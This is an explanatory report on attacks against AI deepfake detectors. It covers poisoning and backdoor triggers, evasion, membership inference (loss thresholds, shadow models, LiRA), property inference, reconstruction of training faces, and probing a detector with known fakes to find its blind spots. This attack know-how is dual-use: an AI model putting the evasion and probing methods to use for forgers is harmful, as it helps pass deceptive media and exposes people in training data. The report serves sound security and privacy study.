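# Security attacks on AI-based deepfake detectors

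## What is a deepfake detector made of, and where can it be attacked?

A deepfake detector is a machine-learning system that takes an image, video or voice recording and either labels it real or fake or scores how likely it is to be fake. Deepfakes are media that a neural network has made or altered, often to put one person's face on another's body or to move someone's lips to words they never spoke. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton et al., 2020) points out that forensic experts can examine a single important video by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. Untrained viewers are not much help either. In a test reported in *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino et al., 2019), 204 people, mostly computer science students, correctly judged 68.7% of uncompressed frames and 58.7% of heavily compressed ones, where guessing gives 50%.

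Detectors do far better than that on standard tests. But Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, argue that detection is fundamentally a security problem, because people who make fakes will adapt to the detector. An adversary can also start much earlier, while the developers are still collecting data or downloading software. Following one video through a detector, and then following how the detector is built, helps show where attacks can occur.

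### From file to verdict

When someone uploads a clip of a person speaking, the detector first decodes the compressed video into still frames. It usually does this with a general-purpose video library, so the first code to handle an untrusted file is code that the detector's developers did not write.

The next component is the face extractor, which finds the face in each frame and cuts it out. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, sample 32 frames per video, find the faces with the ready-made RetinaFace program and leave a margin of 12.5% around each. Cropping improves accuracy. In an early version of their paper, Rössler and colleagues correctly classified 97.5% of lightly compressed frames from the cropped face, but only 80.6% when they gave the same type of network the whole frame.

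Each crop then goes to the classifier, a neural network that returns a probability that the face is fake. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions of learned numbers that developers usually distribute as a file. Developers do not specify what the classifier should look for, so it may pick up a colour mismatch between face and neck, a faint edge where a program pasted the face in, or something that no developer has noticed.

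The detector still has to combine many scores into one. If a frame shows several faces, Shiohara and Yamasaki take the highest score, then average over the frames. If the extractor finds no face in any frame, they assign the video a score of 0.5. The detector then compares the video's score with a threshold to label it real or fake. These rules matter for security. If a fake face appears in 8 of the 32 frames and scores 0.9 there, while the other 24 frames score 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the video passes as real at a threshold of 0.5. At the same threshold, the label of a video with no detectable face depends on how the code handles a tie.

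### Where the training data come from

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and many face detectors learn from the same few public collections. FaceForensics++ is the most common starting point. To build it, Rössler and colleagues searched YouTube with tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog", and kept clips in which a nearly front-facing face stays visible throughout. The result was 1,000 clips, which FMI Data Index's *Face Forensics++ Benchmark Dataset* traces to 977 YouTube videos. From these the team made 4,000 fakes by running four deepfake methods, that is, techniques for producing fakes, over the whole set:

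- **DeepFakes**, a particular program as well as the name of the genre, swaps faces with a neural network. It trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of two people, then passes one person's face through the other's decoder.
- **FaceSwap** also replaces the face, but with a 3D template and conventional computer graphics.
- **Face2Face** keeps the person's identity and transfers someone else's expressions onto the face.
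- **NeuralTextures** re-renders the face with a learned model and, in this dataset, changes only the mouth region.

*Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey of detector reliability, reports that 1,000 fakes made with a fifth method, FaceShifter, were later added to *FaceForensics++*. The standard split uses 720 of the original videos for training and 140 each for validation and testing. *KoDF* (2021), the paper behind a Korean deepfake dataset, notes that the people in the clips did not give explicit consent. Outsiders can request the clips through a form on the *FaceForensics++* project page, and the team sends a download script to applicants it accepts.

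For its Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to let software manipulate their faces, though time and computing limits meant that only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset. The training set has 119,154 ten-second clips of 486 people, and 100,000 of the clips are fake. Facebook then ran a public competition on the data, which drew 2,114 teams. According to Dolhansky and colleagues, the leading entries combined existing components, including the face detector MTCNN and two image-recognition networks, Xception and EfficientNet.

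The third collection, Celeb-DF, contains 590 genuine YouTube interview clips of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps between them. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Celeb-DF*, 2019) built it because the fakes in earlier datasets had visible seams, mismatched colours and blurry faces, so a detector's high score on them was weak evidence that it could catch the fakes in circulation. Like the people in FaceForensics++, the celebrities had not agreed to take part.

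### A borrowed network and a finished product

Developers usually start a classifier from weights that somebody else has trained. Cao and Gong began with Xception, whose published weights were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced the last layer, which had one output per category, with a layer that had two outputs, one for real and one for fake. They trained the new layer alone for three passes through the data and then the whole network for fifteen more. This further training on a narrower task is called fine-tuning. The six classifiers they made this way reached accuracies between 94% and 99% on test faces from the same sources as their training faces. Some newer detectors start instead from CLIP, a larger network trained to match images with captions.

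They then package the finished classifier with the extractor, the decoder and the other dependencies (third-party software the detector needs to run), and either publish the bundle or offer it as an online service. A detector can also have a lot of other software around the classifier. In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley describe FakeFinder, a prototype that puts a web front end, a programming interface and a set of cloud servers around six classifiers from outside teams.

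### Collected fakes or home-made ones

There are two ways to supply the fake half of the training set. The older way is to collect finished deepfakes, as in the datasets above, and train the network on them alongside genuine videos. A network trained this way tends to learn the quirks of the deepfake methods in its training set and miss deepfakes made with other methods.

The alternative uses no deepfakes at all. Shiohara and Yamasaki make what they call self-blended images while the training runs. The program copies one genuine face twice, into a "source" and a "target", and changes the colour or sharpness of one copy. It resizes and shifts the source slightly, draws a mask over the facial region, distorts the mask at random, and blends the copies:

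I_SB = I_s ⊙ M + I_t ⊙ (1 − M)

I_s is the source, I_t the target, M the mask and ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result shows the source where M is 1, the target where M is 0, and a mixture where M is in between. The network trains on the blend as "fake" and the target as "real". The two differ only in the traces the program added, so the network has to learn those traces and cannot use the person's identity or the look of the room to tell the images apart. An earlier technique, Face X-ray, blends the faces of two different people and trains the network to find the boundary.

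Self-blending transfers well to some unfamiliar fakes. Shiohara and Yamasaki's classifier, trained only on the genuine half of FaceForensics++, reached an AUC of 93.2% on Celeb-DF. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video. In their comparison, the best competitor trained on both genuine videos and collected fakes reached 86.9%. The lead was smaller on DFDC, at 72.4% against 71.0%. The approach also assumes that a fake contains a blend, and researchers at the Vector Institute point out that current generators can produce entire frames with no blending step (Help Net Security, *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*).

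The two ways of training give an attacker different access to the training data. A team that collects fakes has to trust whoever made and labelled them. Blending its own fakes removes that dependence, but the team still has to get genuine faces from somewhere, and whatever those pictures contain ends up in both the real and fake halves of the training set.

### Who can reach what

An attacker may want a detector to label a fake as real, or to label a genuine recording as fake because it embarrasses them. Other attackers want to learn whose faces are in the training data, or to control the host computer that runs the detector.

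| Attacker | What they can touch | What they are likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as a person who posts or contributes videos that developers collect | Training examples and sometimes their labels | To pass a fake later, or to discredit a genuine recording |
| Model publisher | The weights file and any code that comes with it | To control verdicts, or to take over the host that loads the file |
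| Package maintainer, or someone who has stolen the maintainer's account | The decoder, the face extractor or another dependency | Mostly to take over the host, though altered code can also change verdicts |
| Paying user of the service | The files they submit and the answers they get back | To learn who is in the data, or to test a fake until it passes |
| Intruder on the server | Weights, settings, stored uploads and possibly the training data | Any of the four aims |

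The data supplier needs no special position. Cao and Gong describe developers who crowdsource faces from social media users, and an attacker could contribute to such a dataset just by opening some accounts. The paying user has black-box access, meaning they can query the model and see its answers. An intruder who copies the weights has white-box access and can study the model at leisure, as can anyone if the developers publish the weights.

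The attacks differ in when they happen. *Poisoning* is tampering with the training data before or during training, so that the developers themselves build the fault into the classifier. *Supply-chain compromise* happens when developers download or update a model or package. *Membership inference* happens after training, when an attacker uses the model's behaviour to work out whether a given person or example was in its training data, without changing anything. *Evasion* also happens after training, and means altering an input so that an intact detector misjudges it. The categories can overlap, since a published weights file may come from training on poisoned data.

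When Cao and Gong wrote in 2021, researchers had studied almost no attacks on detectors other than evasion. They cite experiments in which small, calculated changes to a fake face led a classifier to label it real, including changes that survived video compression. Their own experiments showed that random noise can stop a face extractor from finding the face. Evasion leaves the detector's weights, code and training data unchanged, and the attacker usually has to work on each new fake. Poisoning and supply-chain compromise alter the detector itself, and one alteration can sometimes work for every fake the attacker later submits. Restoring a clean copy of the weights therefore removes a fault introduced by poisoning but does nothing against evasion.

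### How to measure a detector, and an attack on it

Researchers in this field usually count a fake as a "positive". A detector tested on 500 fakes and 500 genuine videos might flag 450 of the fakes and, wrongly, 25 of the genuine videos. Its *true positive rate* is the share of fakes it flags, 450 out of 500 or 90%. Its *false positive rate* is the share of genuine videos it flags, 25 out of 500 or 5%. Its *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 450 fakes plus 475 genuine videos out of 1,000, or 92.5%.

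That figure flatters the detector, because half of the test videos are fake and hardly any real stream of uploads looks like that. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the true proportion may be below one in a million. They correct for it with a weighted precision, an estimate of the share of alarms that would be right in real traffic:

wP = TP / (TP + α · FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms in the test, and α is how many times more genuine videos there are per fake in real traffic than in the test set. With one fake in 10,000 uploads, α is 9,999, and the detector above has a precision of 450 / (450 + 9,999 × 25), or about 0.18%, so only about one alarm in 560 would be for an actual fake. On the same traffic, a program that labeled every upload genuine would be 99.99% accurate.

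Unlike these numbers, AUC does not depend on the threshold chosen. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that every fake scores above every genuine video. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine videos score 0.5 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Researchers compute AUC per frame, or per video after averaging the frames, and the two can differ by several points. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Their average video-level AUC was 80.9% on the original Celeb-DF and 73.8% on a new collection with 22 deepfake methods, where the frame-level average was 69.6%. If an attack appears to lower a detector's AUC by a few points, that drop should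 therefore be compared with the drop that newer fakes cause without an attack.

Poisoning requires two more measures because its most useful result for an attacker is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, the *trigger*. *Benign accuracy* is the poisoned detector's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that the detector puts in the class the attacker chose. If the detector in the example were poisoned, it might still judge 920 of the 1,000 ordinary test videos correctly, a benign accuracy of 92%. With the trigger added to the 500 fakes, it might call 480 of them real, an attack success rate of 96%. The clean detector already missed 10% of the fakes, so the trigger would account for at most 86 percentage points of the attack success rate. A developer who ran only the ordinary test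 would see accuracy fall from 92.5% to 92% and would have little reason to investigate further.

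## Can an outsider find out whether a face was in the training data?

Someone who can submit files to a detector and read its scores may be able to learn whether a particular face was in the training data. Researchers have studied this attack, called membership inference, for about ten years, mostly on models that classify everyday photographs, purchase records or text, but apparently none has tried it on a deepfake detector. The closest results suggest that an outsider would usually fail to confirm that a well-trained detector was trained on a particular image, but would probably have more success with a person who appears in many frames.

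### Why a model behaves differently on examples it has seen

During training, a program repeatedly runs the classifier on labelled faces and adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each answer was. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives a genuine face a 30% probability of being fake, p is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36. If training lowers that probability to 0.2%, p rises to 0.998 and the loss falls to 0.002.

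Part of this improvement comes from patterns that hold for other faces, such as the absence of a pasted edge, and the rest comes from details specific to that one picture. Say a clip shows a singer under a hard stage light that leaves a bright line along her jaw. Most classifiers might mistake the line for a blending seam and rate the clip as more likely to be fake. A classifier that has seen the clip many times with the label "real" may learn to rate it as real despite the line. If the detector is unusually confident that the clip is real, an outsider has a clue that it was in the training set.

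Neural networks can memorise many such exceptions. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, cite experiments in which standard networks memorised whole datasets with random labels, where there was no pattern to learn. They also cite work suggesting that the most accurate models may need to memorise some of their data. A model that does much better on its training examples than on new ones from the same source has *overfitted*, and most attacks exploit that difference.

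### A threshold on the loss

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes the simplest attack, in which the attacker classifies an example as a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold. The loss depends only on the model's confidence in the correct label, so the attacker can set a threshold on that confidence instead. The attacker has to know the correct label, but someone asking about their own video already knows whether it is real.

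Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 25,000 of the photographs and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The network was 92% accurate on new photographs. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but only 48% of the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members.

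So the attack could rule out photographs, but it could not confirm that any particular one was in the training data. A sharp, evenly lit face will get a low loss from almost any detector, including detectors that weren't trained on it. Rezaei (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, similarly concludes that the first generation of attacks did little better than labeling an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly.

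### Shadow models

An attacker who has similar data can practise first. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced *shadow models*, imitations of the target that the attacker trains privately. Against a deepfake detector, the steps would be:

1. Collect faces like those the detector learned from, and train several classifiers on different parts of the collection.
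2. Give each of these shadow models its own training faces and an equal number of faces it has never seen.
3. Record the scores and mark each one "in" or "out". The attacker knows which is which, having chosen the training sets.
4. Train a second classifier to tell the "in" scores from the "out" scores.
5. Query the real detector with the face in question and pass its score to the second classifier.

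*ML-Leaks* (2018) later reduced the work by using one shadow model instead of several. Even so, shadow-model attacks were only modestly accurate for the effort they took. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), an attack with five shadow models on a classifier of purchase records was wrong about roughly a third of the records it flagged as training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* found that the plain loss threshold was nearly as accurate as the shadow-model attack. The second classifier applies the same rule to easy and hard examples, so it still mistakes faces that are easy to classify for faces in the training data.

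### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues kept the shadow models but used them to study one example at a time. They call their attack LiRA, for "likelihood ratio attack". The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the face in question in their training data and some without it. Each model gives a confidence p in the correct label, which the attacker converts to a *logit*:

φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

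The logit spreads out the scores that crowd together near 1, and across many models its values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker calculates the mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in (a measure of spread) of the logits from models that had seen the face, and the corresponding μ_out and σ_out for models that had not. Then the attacker queries the real detector. If the logit of its answer is x, the likelihood ratio is

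Λ = N(x; μ_in, σ_in) / N(x; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at x. A ratio of 10 means that this answer is ten times as likely from a model that had seen the face as from one that had not. The attacker calls the face a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same score can catch more members at the same false positive rate, provided that the two curves are right.

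Here is an example with invented numbers. A detector gives a genuine face a 0.2% probability of being fake, so p = 0.998 and the logit is about 6.2. Shadow models trained with the face give logits with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while those trained without it give a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. At 6.2, the normal curve for the first group has a height of 0.391 and the curve for the second has a height of 0.091, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.3.

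The probability that the face was in the training data also depends on how likely membership was beforehand. If 1% of such faces were in the training data, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4.3 makes them 4.3 to 99, a probability of about 4%. No answer from the detector could settle whether this face was in the training data, because with these two curves the ratio peaks at about 7.4, when the logit is 7.6, which would raise the probability to only 7%.

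For the singer with the bright line along her jaw, suppose that models trained without her clip give a mean logit of only 1, a confidence of 73%, and that the other numbers are unchanged. The same score of 0.998 now gives a likelihood ratio of about 600, which raises a 1% prior to about 86%. A loss threshold would treat the two faces identically because the detector gave them the same score.

The two cases differ in what *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples* (Xu and Tan, 2025) calls *self-influence*, which is an example's logit from the target model minus its average logit from models trained without it. It is 2.2 for the ordinary face and 5.2 for the singer. Xu and Tan found that LiRA often misses members with low self-influence, so a negative result is weak evidence that an ordinary face was absent.

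Training new models for every face takes a lot of computation. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version of LiRA that takes less. It leaves out the "in" curve, so the attacker can reuse the same shadow models for any face those models were not trained on. The attacker then works out how often a model not trained on the face would give a logit at least as high as the detector's. For the ordinary face above, that is about 7% of the time, which is too often to support a claim that the face was in the training data.

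### Why an average success rate is misleading

In these attacks, a "positive" is an example the attacker calls a member, so a false positive is a non-member wrongly flagged. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless. On CIFAR-10, the loss threshold caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

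The false positive rate also matters because most faces were not in the training set. Zhu, Yang and Lian (2025) ran 21 attacks on several kinds of model in *TDDBench*. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA caught 12% of the members and the loss threshold caught 0.9%. Suppose the same rates held for a detector, and someone tested 100,000 faces, 1,000 of which were in its training data. LiRA would flag 120 members and 990 non-members, so about one in nine flagged faces would be a member. The loss threshold would flag 9 members and 990 non-members.

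Even LiRA's published results may overstate its accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that earlier researchers often set the threshold using the target's own training data, which no outsider has, and assumed that half of the candidates were members. In their own tests, the attacker had 256 shadow models and had to set the threshold from those alone, and at most 10% of the candidates were members. The share of flagged examples that were actually members often fell from nearly 100% to much lower. The list of flagged examples also changed considerably between training runs. Ranking the examples by likelihood ratio gave steadier results than flagging everything above a threshold.

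### One image or one person

LiRA tests whether one exact image was in the training data. People worried about their privacy usually want to know whether the developers used any footage of them, and they may not have the particular frames needed for the test.

Rezaei built an attack that infers whether a model was trained on pictures of a given person. It targets models that turn each picture into a list of numbers, where the lists for pictures of the same person are close together. The attacker submits several pictures of the person and measures how tightly the results cluster, using their average distance from the centre and from one another. The attack was accurate even when none of the submitted pictures had been in the training data, and using several pictures improved it. For voices, *SLMIA-SR* (2023) shows how an attacker can infer whether a speaker-recognition system was trained on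 any recording of a given speaker, and *The Audio Auditor* (2019) does the same for speech-transcription services.

Video should make it easier to find out whether a face was in the training data, partly because most frames in a clip are nearly alike. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If the training program samples 32 of them, the classifier trains on the same face in the same light 32 times in each pass through the data. Facebook's DFDC training set has about 245 clips per person. In FaceForensics++, each original clip also supplied the scene for four fakes.

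How often an image is repeated in training seems to affect how well a test can identify it as a training image. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference*, DeAlcala, Mancera and colleagues (2024) trained a face-recognition network on a dataset split into four equal parts. Each pass included the images in one part once and those in the other parts 10, 20 or 30 times. They concluded that the number of repetitions had a significant effect.

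An attacker with video can also combine many weak clues. If four pictures of a person were independent and each gave a likelihood ratio of 4.3, the combined ratio would be 4.3⁴, or about 340, which would raise a 1% prior to about 78%. But neighbouring frames are far from independent. Soft light that makes the detector overconfident about one frame will make it overconfident about the next, so multiplying the ratios counts the same clue twice. A careful attacker would use pictures from separate recordings, or average the logits over all of the person's frames and fit the two bell curves to those averages, using shadow models trained on either all of the person's footage or none of it.

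### The nearest evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested membership inference on a detector of deepfakes, synthetic images or spoofed voices. Work such as *GenAI Confessions* (2025) can help someone find out whether an image generator was trained on their picture, which is a separate question.

The model in TDDBench most like a deepfake detector is a network that Zhu and colleagues trained to sort photographs of celebrities' faces into two classes. They used the 202,599 photographs in CelebA, training on a quarter, using another quarter as non-members, and reserving the remaining half for attacks that need extra data. They repeated the experiment five times with new random splits. The network was 98.8% accurate on the training photographs and 97.6% accurate on the non-members. All 21 attacks did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 50.1% and 52.6%. The table also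 shows results for some of their other models.

| What the model sorts | Classes | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples | AUC of loss threshold | AUC of LiRA | AUC of best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 100% | 58.3% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 98.1% | 87.7% | 63.5% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Medical images (BloodMNIST) | 8 | 98.9% | 95.5% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
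| Faces (CelebA) | 2 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 2 | 94.7% | 83.3% | 58.2% | 75.3% | 77.3% |

A model with only two classes can still be vulnerable to these attacks, even though it has little information to give away. Zhu and colleagues made their two-class film-review model by fine-tuning a pretrained network, much as detector developers fine-tune Xception. It was 11 points more accurate on reviews it had seen than on new ones, and the best attack reached an AUC of 77.3%. Among the image models, too, the attacks did best where the gap between the two accuracies was widest.

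The AUC near 50% on CelebA is an average, so a few unusual faces could still have been badly exposed. The random splits also divided photographs rather than people. CelebA has several photographs of most celebrities, so the same person could be on both sides of a split. The experiment therefore cannot show how well a person-level attack would work.

Tests on face recognition give much higher figures. DeAlcala and colleagues trained AdaFace, a face-recognition model, on 5.2 million images of about 91,000 people. Their membership inference test (MINT) is for auditors who have the developer's cooperation. The auditor gets access to the model and some of its training images, then trains a small network to tell whether an image was in the training data. The test was right 81% of the time when it used only the model's output, a list of 512 numbers per face, and 84% of the time when it instead used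 values from four of the model's inner layers. Changes to how the recognition model was trained raised the best result to 87%.

These figures probably overstate what such a test can do. All the members came from one database and all the non-members from others, so the small network may have partly learned to recognise a database by its cropping or image quality. DeAlcala and colleagues held back one outside database for the final test, but the network could still have learned what the training database looks like. Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same source.

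In *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019) attacked a model that identifies speakers by their voices. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, they identified 90.8% of the training set's members, and 85.9% of their claims of membership were correct. On recordings from noisier surroundings, 78.3% of such claims were correct. There is reason to expect a weaker sign of membership from a deepfake detector, though this would have to be measured. Unlike a model that identifies speakers or faces, a detector doesn't need to learn what individual people sound or look like, and developers try to stop it from using identity as a shortcut.

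### What carries over to a detector

The CelebA model probably resembles a typical detector more than the CIFAR models do. Cao and Gong's six classifiers were all at least 94% accurate on new faces from familiar sources, so the gap between their accuracy on training faces and on new ones was at most six points. But a detector can be right about both a training face and a new one and still be more confident about the training face, for example 0.998 compared with 0.98. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of a model's average loss on test data to its average loss on training data predicts LiRA's success well, and that this ratio can be large even when the accuracy gap is small.

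Detector training also uses augmentation and starts from pretrained weights, both of which weaken the attack. Augmentation randomly crops, recolours or compresses each face, so the network rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice. Jebreel and Sánchez found that augmentation combined with other standard measures against overfitting weakened LiRA significantly, and that starting from a pretrained network weakened it further and made the model more accurate. They tested purchase records and photographs of objects and traffic signs, so the size of the effect may be different for deepfake detectors. Augmentation also doesn't remove the signal altogether. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation, and LiRA still identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

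The effect of self-blending is harder to predict. Each genuine face appears in both the real and fake halves of the training set, so memorizing identities doesn't lower the loss. That might reduce leakage about people. But *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) reports greater privacy risks for real images when developers add generated images to the training data. This result may not apply to detectors, because the generated images in that work supplement the real ones in an ordinary classification task, whereas a detector learns to separate the two.

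Other features of detectors favour the attacker. Some detectors average the answers of several networks, and Rezaei found that training examples are generally easier to identify by attacking such an ensemble than by attacking a single network. Shadow models work best when they resemble the target. In TDDBench, LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.0% to 61.0% when the shadow models used a different type of network, MobileNet. An attacker can make a good guess at a deepfake detector's network because so many developers start from the same few.

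The training data are a harder problem for the attacker. Anyone can look up which celebrities are in Celeb-DF, so membership is secret only when a company has collected its own footage, which is also the hardest footage for an outsider to imitate. If the attacker trains the shadow models on public datasets instead, both bell curves could be in the wrong place. For example, if the company's videos are sharper than the public ones, its detector may be more confident about every sharp face, whether or not that face was in the training data.

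An intruder who has copied the weights can examine the model's inner layers as well as its scores. In *LeakBoost*, Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) probe these layers to create an image that they pass to an existing membership attack. They report that this substantially improves the attack at low false positive rates on several image classifiers. Earlier studies reviewed by Jebreel and Sánchez found that reading a model's internals added little to what its outputs already revealed.

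### Can a positive result prove anything?

If someone runs LiRA on a company's detector, gets a high ratio for their own face and accuses the company of using their videos, the company can object that the photograph was doctored. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that tiny changes to images that were not in a model's training data can make the model more confident about their correct labels. In some examples, no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is invisible to the eye. Several attacks, including LiRA, then misclassified the altered images as members, because all of them rely on the model's confidence in some form.

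Rezaei describes a way for the company to discredit even an honest accuser. It can generate any number of new images that the accuser's method wrongly identifies as training data, without knowing which method the accuser used. In 2023 he knew of no method that could withstand this. Gao and colleagues have since found a way to detect many of their own doctored images, because the model's loss on such an image tends to change unusually little when its pixels are altered slightly further. The check works best for someone who can read the model's weights, so a court or regulator would do better with the company's cooperation than with queries alone.

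## What else does a detector give away about its training data, and how can leakage be reduced?

Besides checking whether a particular face was in a detector's training data, an attacker may try to learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as which deepfake methods it covers (*property inference*), or to recover the training images themselves (*reconstruction*). Most of the evidence on property inference and reconstruction comes from other kinds of classifier. Reconstruction looks impractical against a full-sized detector, but a forger can find out which deepfake methods a detector handles badly by submitting a few hundred fakes.

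### Facts about the whole dataset

*Lessons Learned* (2022) describes the usual steps of property inference, which resemble those of the shadow-model attack on membership. Say an attacker wants to know whether a company trained its detector on fakes made with FaceShifter. The attacker builds many training sets, half of them with FaceShifter fakes and half without, and trains a shadow detector on each. The attacker then trains another classifier, the *meta-classifier*, to tell the two groups of shadow detectors apart, and applies it to the company's detector.

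The first meta-classifiers compared the models' weights. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, notes that this works poorly on deep networks because they have so many weights, and that later researchers looked for simpler ways to represent them. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes a version that needs only black-box access. The attacker sends every shadow model the same queries and trains the meta-classifier on the answers. In one example, the attacker infers the ratio of men to women in the training data of a model that classifies people by race.

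Image generators are easier targets because an attacker can generate many faces and count those with the property. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) reports that this can be fairly accurate even if the attacker knows nothing about the distribution of the training data. A detector produces no faces to count, so the attacker depends on shadow models that resemble it. An attacker who can also contribute training data may learn more, since *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, cites work in which poisoning increased this kind of leakage.

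*Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines a property inference attack as one that can distinguish between possible distributions of the training data. It points out that such attacks are hard to separate from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture patterns in a distribution. For example, a detector trained on FaceShifter fakes should be better at catching them, so anyone who measures how well it catches them learns something about its training data.

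### Probing with known fakes

Detectors tend to miss fakes made with methods absent from their training data, so a forger would benefit from knowing which methods those are. The forger could look for them without shadow models by making 100 fakes with each of six methods, starting from the same videos, and submitting all 600 to the detector. If it missed 3 to 8 fakes from each of five methods but 45 from the sixth, the forger would use the sixth.

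This test provides weaker evidence about the detector's training data than about its blind spots. A detector may miss fakes from a method it trained on because that method leaves few traces. It may also catch fakes from a method it has never encountered, as Shiohara and Yamasaki's classifier did after training on no finished deepfakes. The forger only cares about the miss rate. Developers can run the same test before release and add the methods their detector misses to its training data. The forger could often skip the test, because many developers name their training datasets in a paper or on a download page.

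### Can anyone recover a face?

*Model inversion*, the older approach to reconstruction, searches for the input that a model scores highest or lowest. Against a detector, it would look for the face that the detector rates most "real" or most "fake". Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, tried this on two-class image classifiers and got only noisy or blurry images typical of each class.

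They then introduced a stronger attack that requires the weights. It relies on a mathematical result about certain networks that have trained for long enough to classify every example correctly. Apart from their overall scale, the weights of such a network approach a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The term ∇Φ describes how the network's output for that image would change if each weight changed slightly. The number λᵢ is zero except for images closest to the boundary between the classes. An attacker who knows θ starts with random noise in place of the images and adjusts the noise and the λ values until the sum comes close to θ.

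Haim and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned to separate animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They recovered dozens of recognisable training images, slightly noisy but otherwise close to the originals. The network was simple, with three fully connected layers, and trained for a million passes. Reconstruction was harder with more training images and with convolutional networks, the family that includes Xception. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that later attacks of this type were still limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks, although researchers have extended them to fine-tuned models. A deepfake detector's training set can be much larger. If a team takes 32 frames from each of the 720 training originals in FaceForensics++ and from the four fakes made from each, it has 115,200 images.

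Even an attacker who reconstructs some training images might not know which results to trust. Haim and colleagues picked out their best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other sets of images can fit the weights equally well, some of them arbitrarily far from the real set. It also found that more thoroughly trained networks were less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions after longer training. Someone attacking a face detector would at least know what faces look like, which would help the search but could also produce a convincing portrait of a person who was never in the data.

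A detector's inner layers contain information about who is in a picture. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) froze classifiers that had been trained on FaceForensics++ to separate real from fake, then trained one additional layer to identify the person from the classifiers' internal values. This worked to varying degrees for every type of network they tried. The researchers think the classifiers learn identity because a face swap produces a face that matches neither of the two people exactly, so certain facial appearances become associated with fakes.

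The extra layer could also identify people in Celeb-DF and in a face-recognition dataset, neither of which the classifiers had trained on. It therefore used a general ability to tell faces apart, and identifying someone this way is not evidence that their footage was in the training data. This result does weaken the assumption that detectors ignore identity, and it makes a person-level membership attack somewhat more plausible.

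### Who could be harmed?

Domingo-Ferrer considers revealing that someone is in a training dataset a weaker disclosure than revealing their identity or a confidential fact about them. It becomes serious if everyone in the dataset shares a sensitive trait, because membership then reveals that trait. Membership in a public collection such as Celeb-DF reveals almost nothing.

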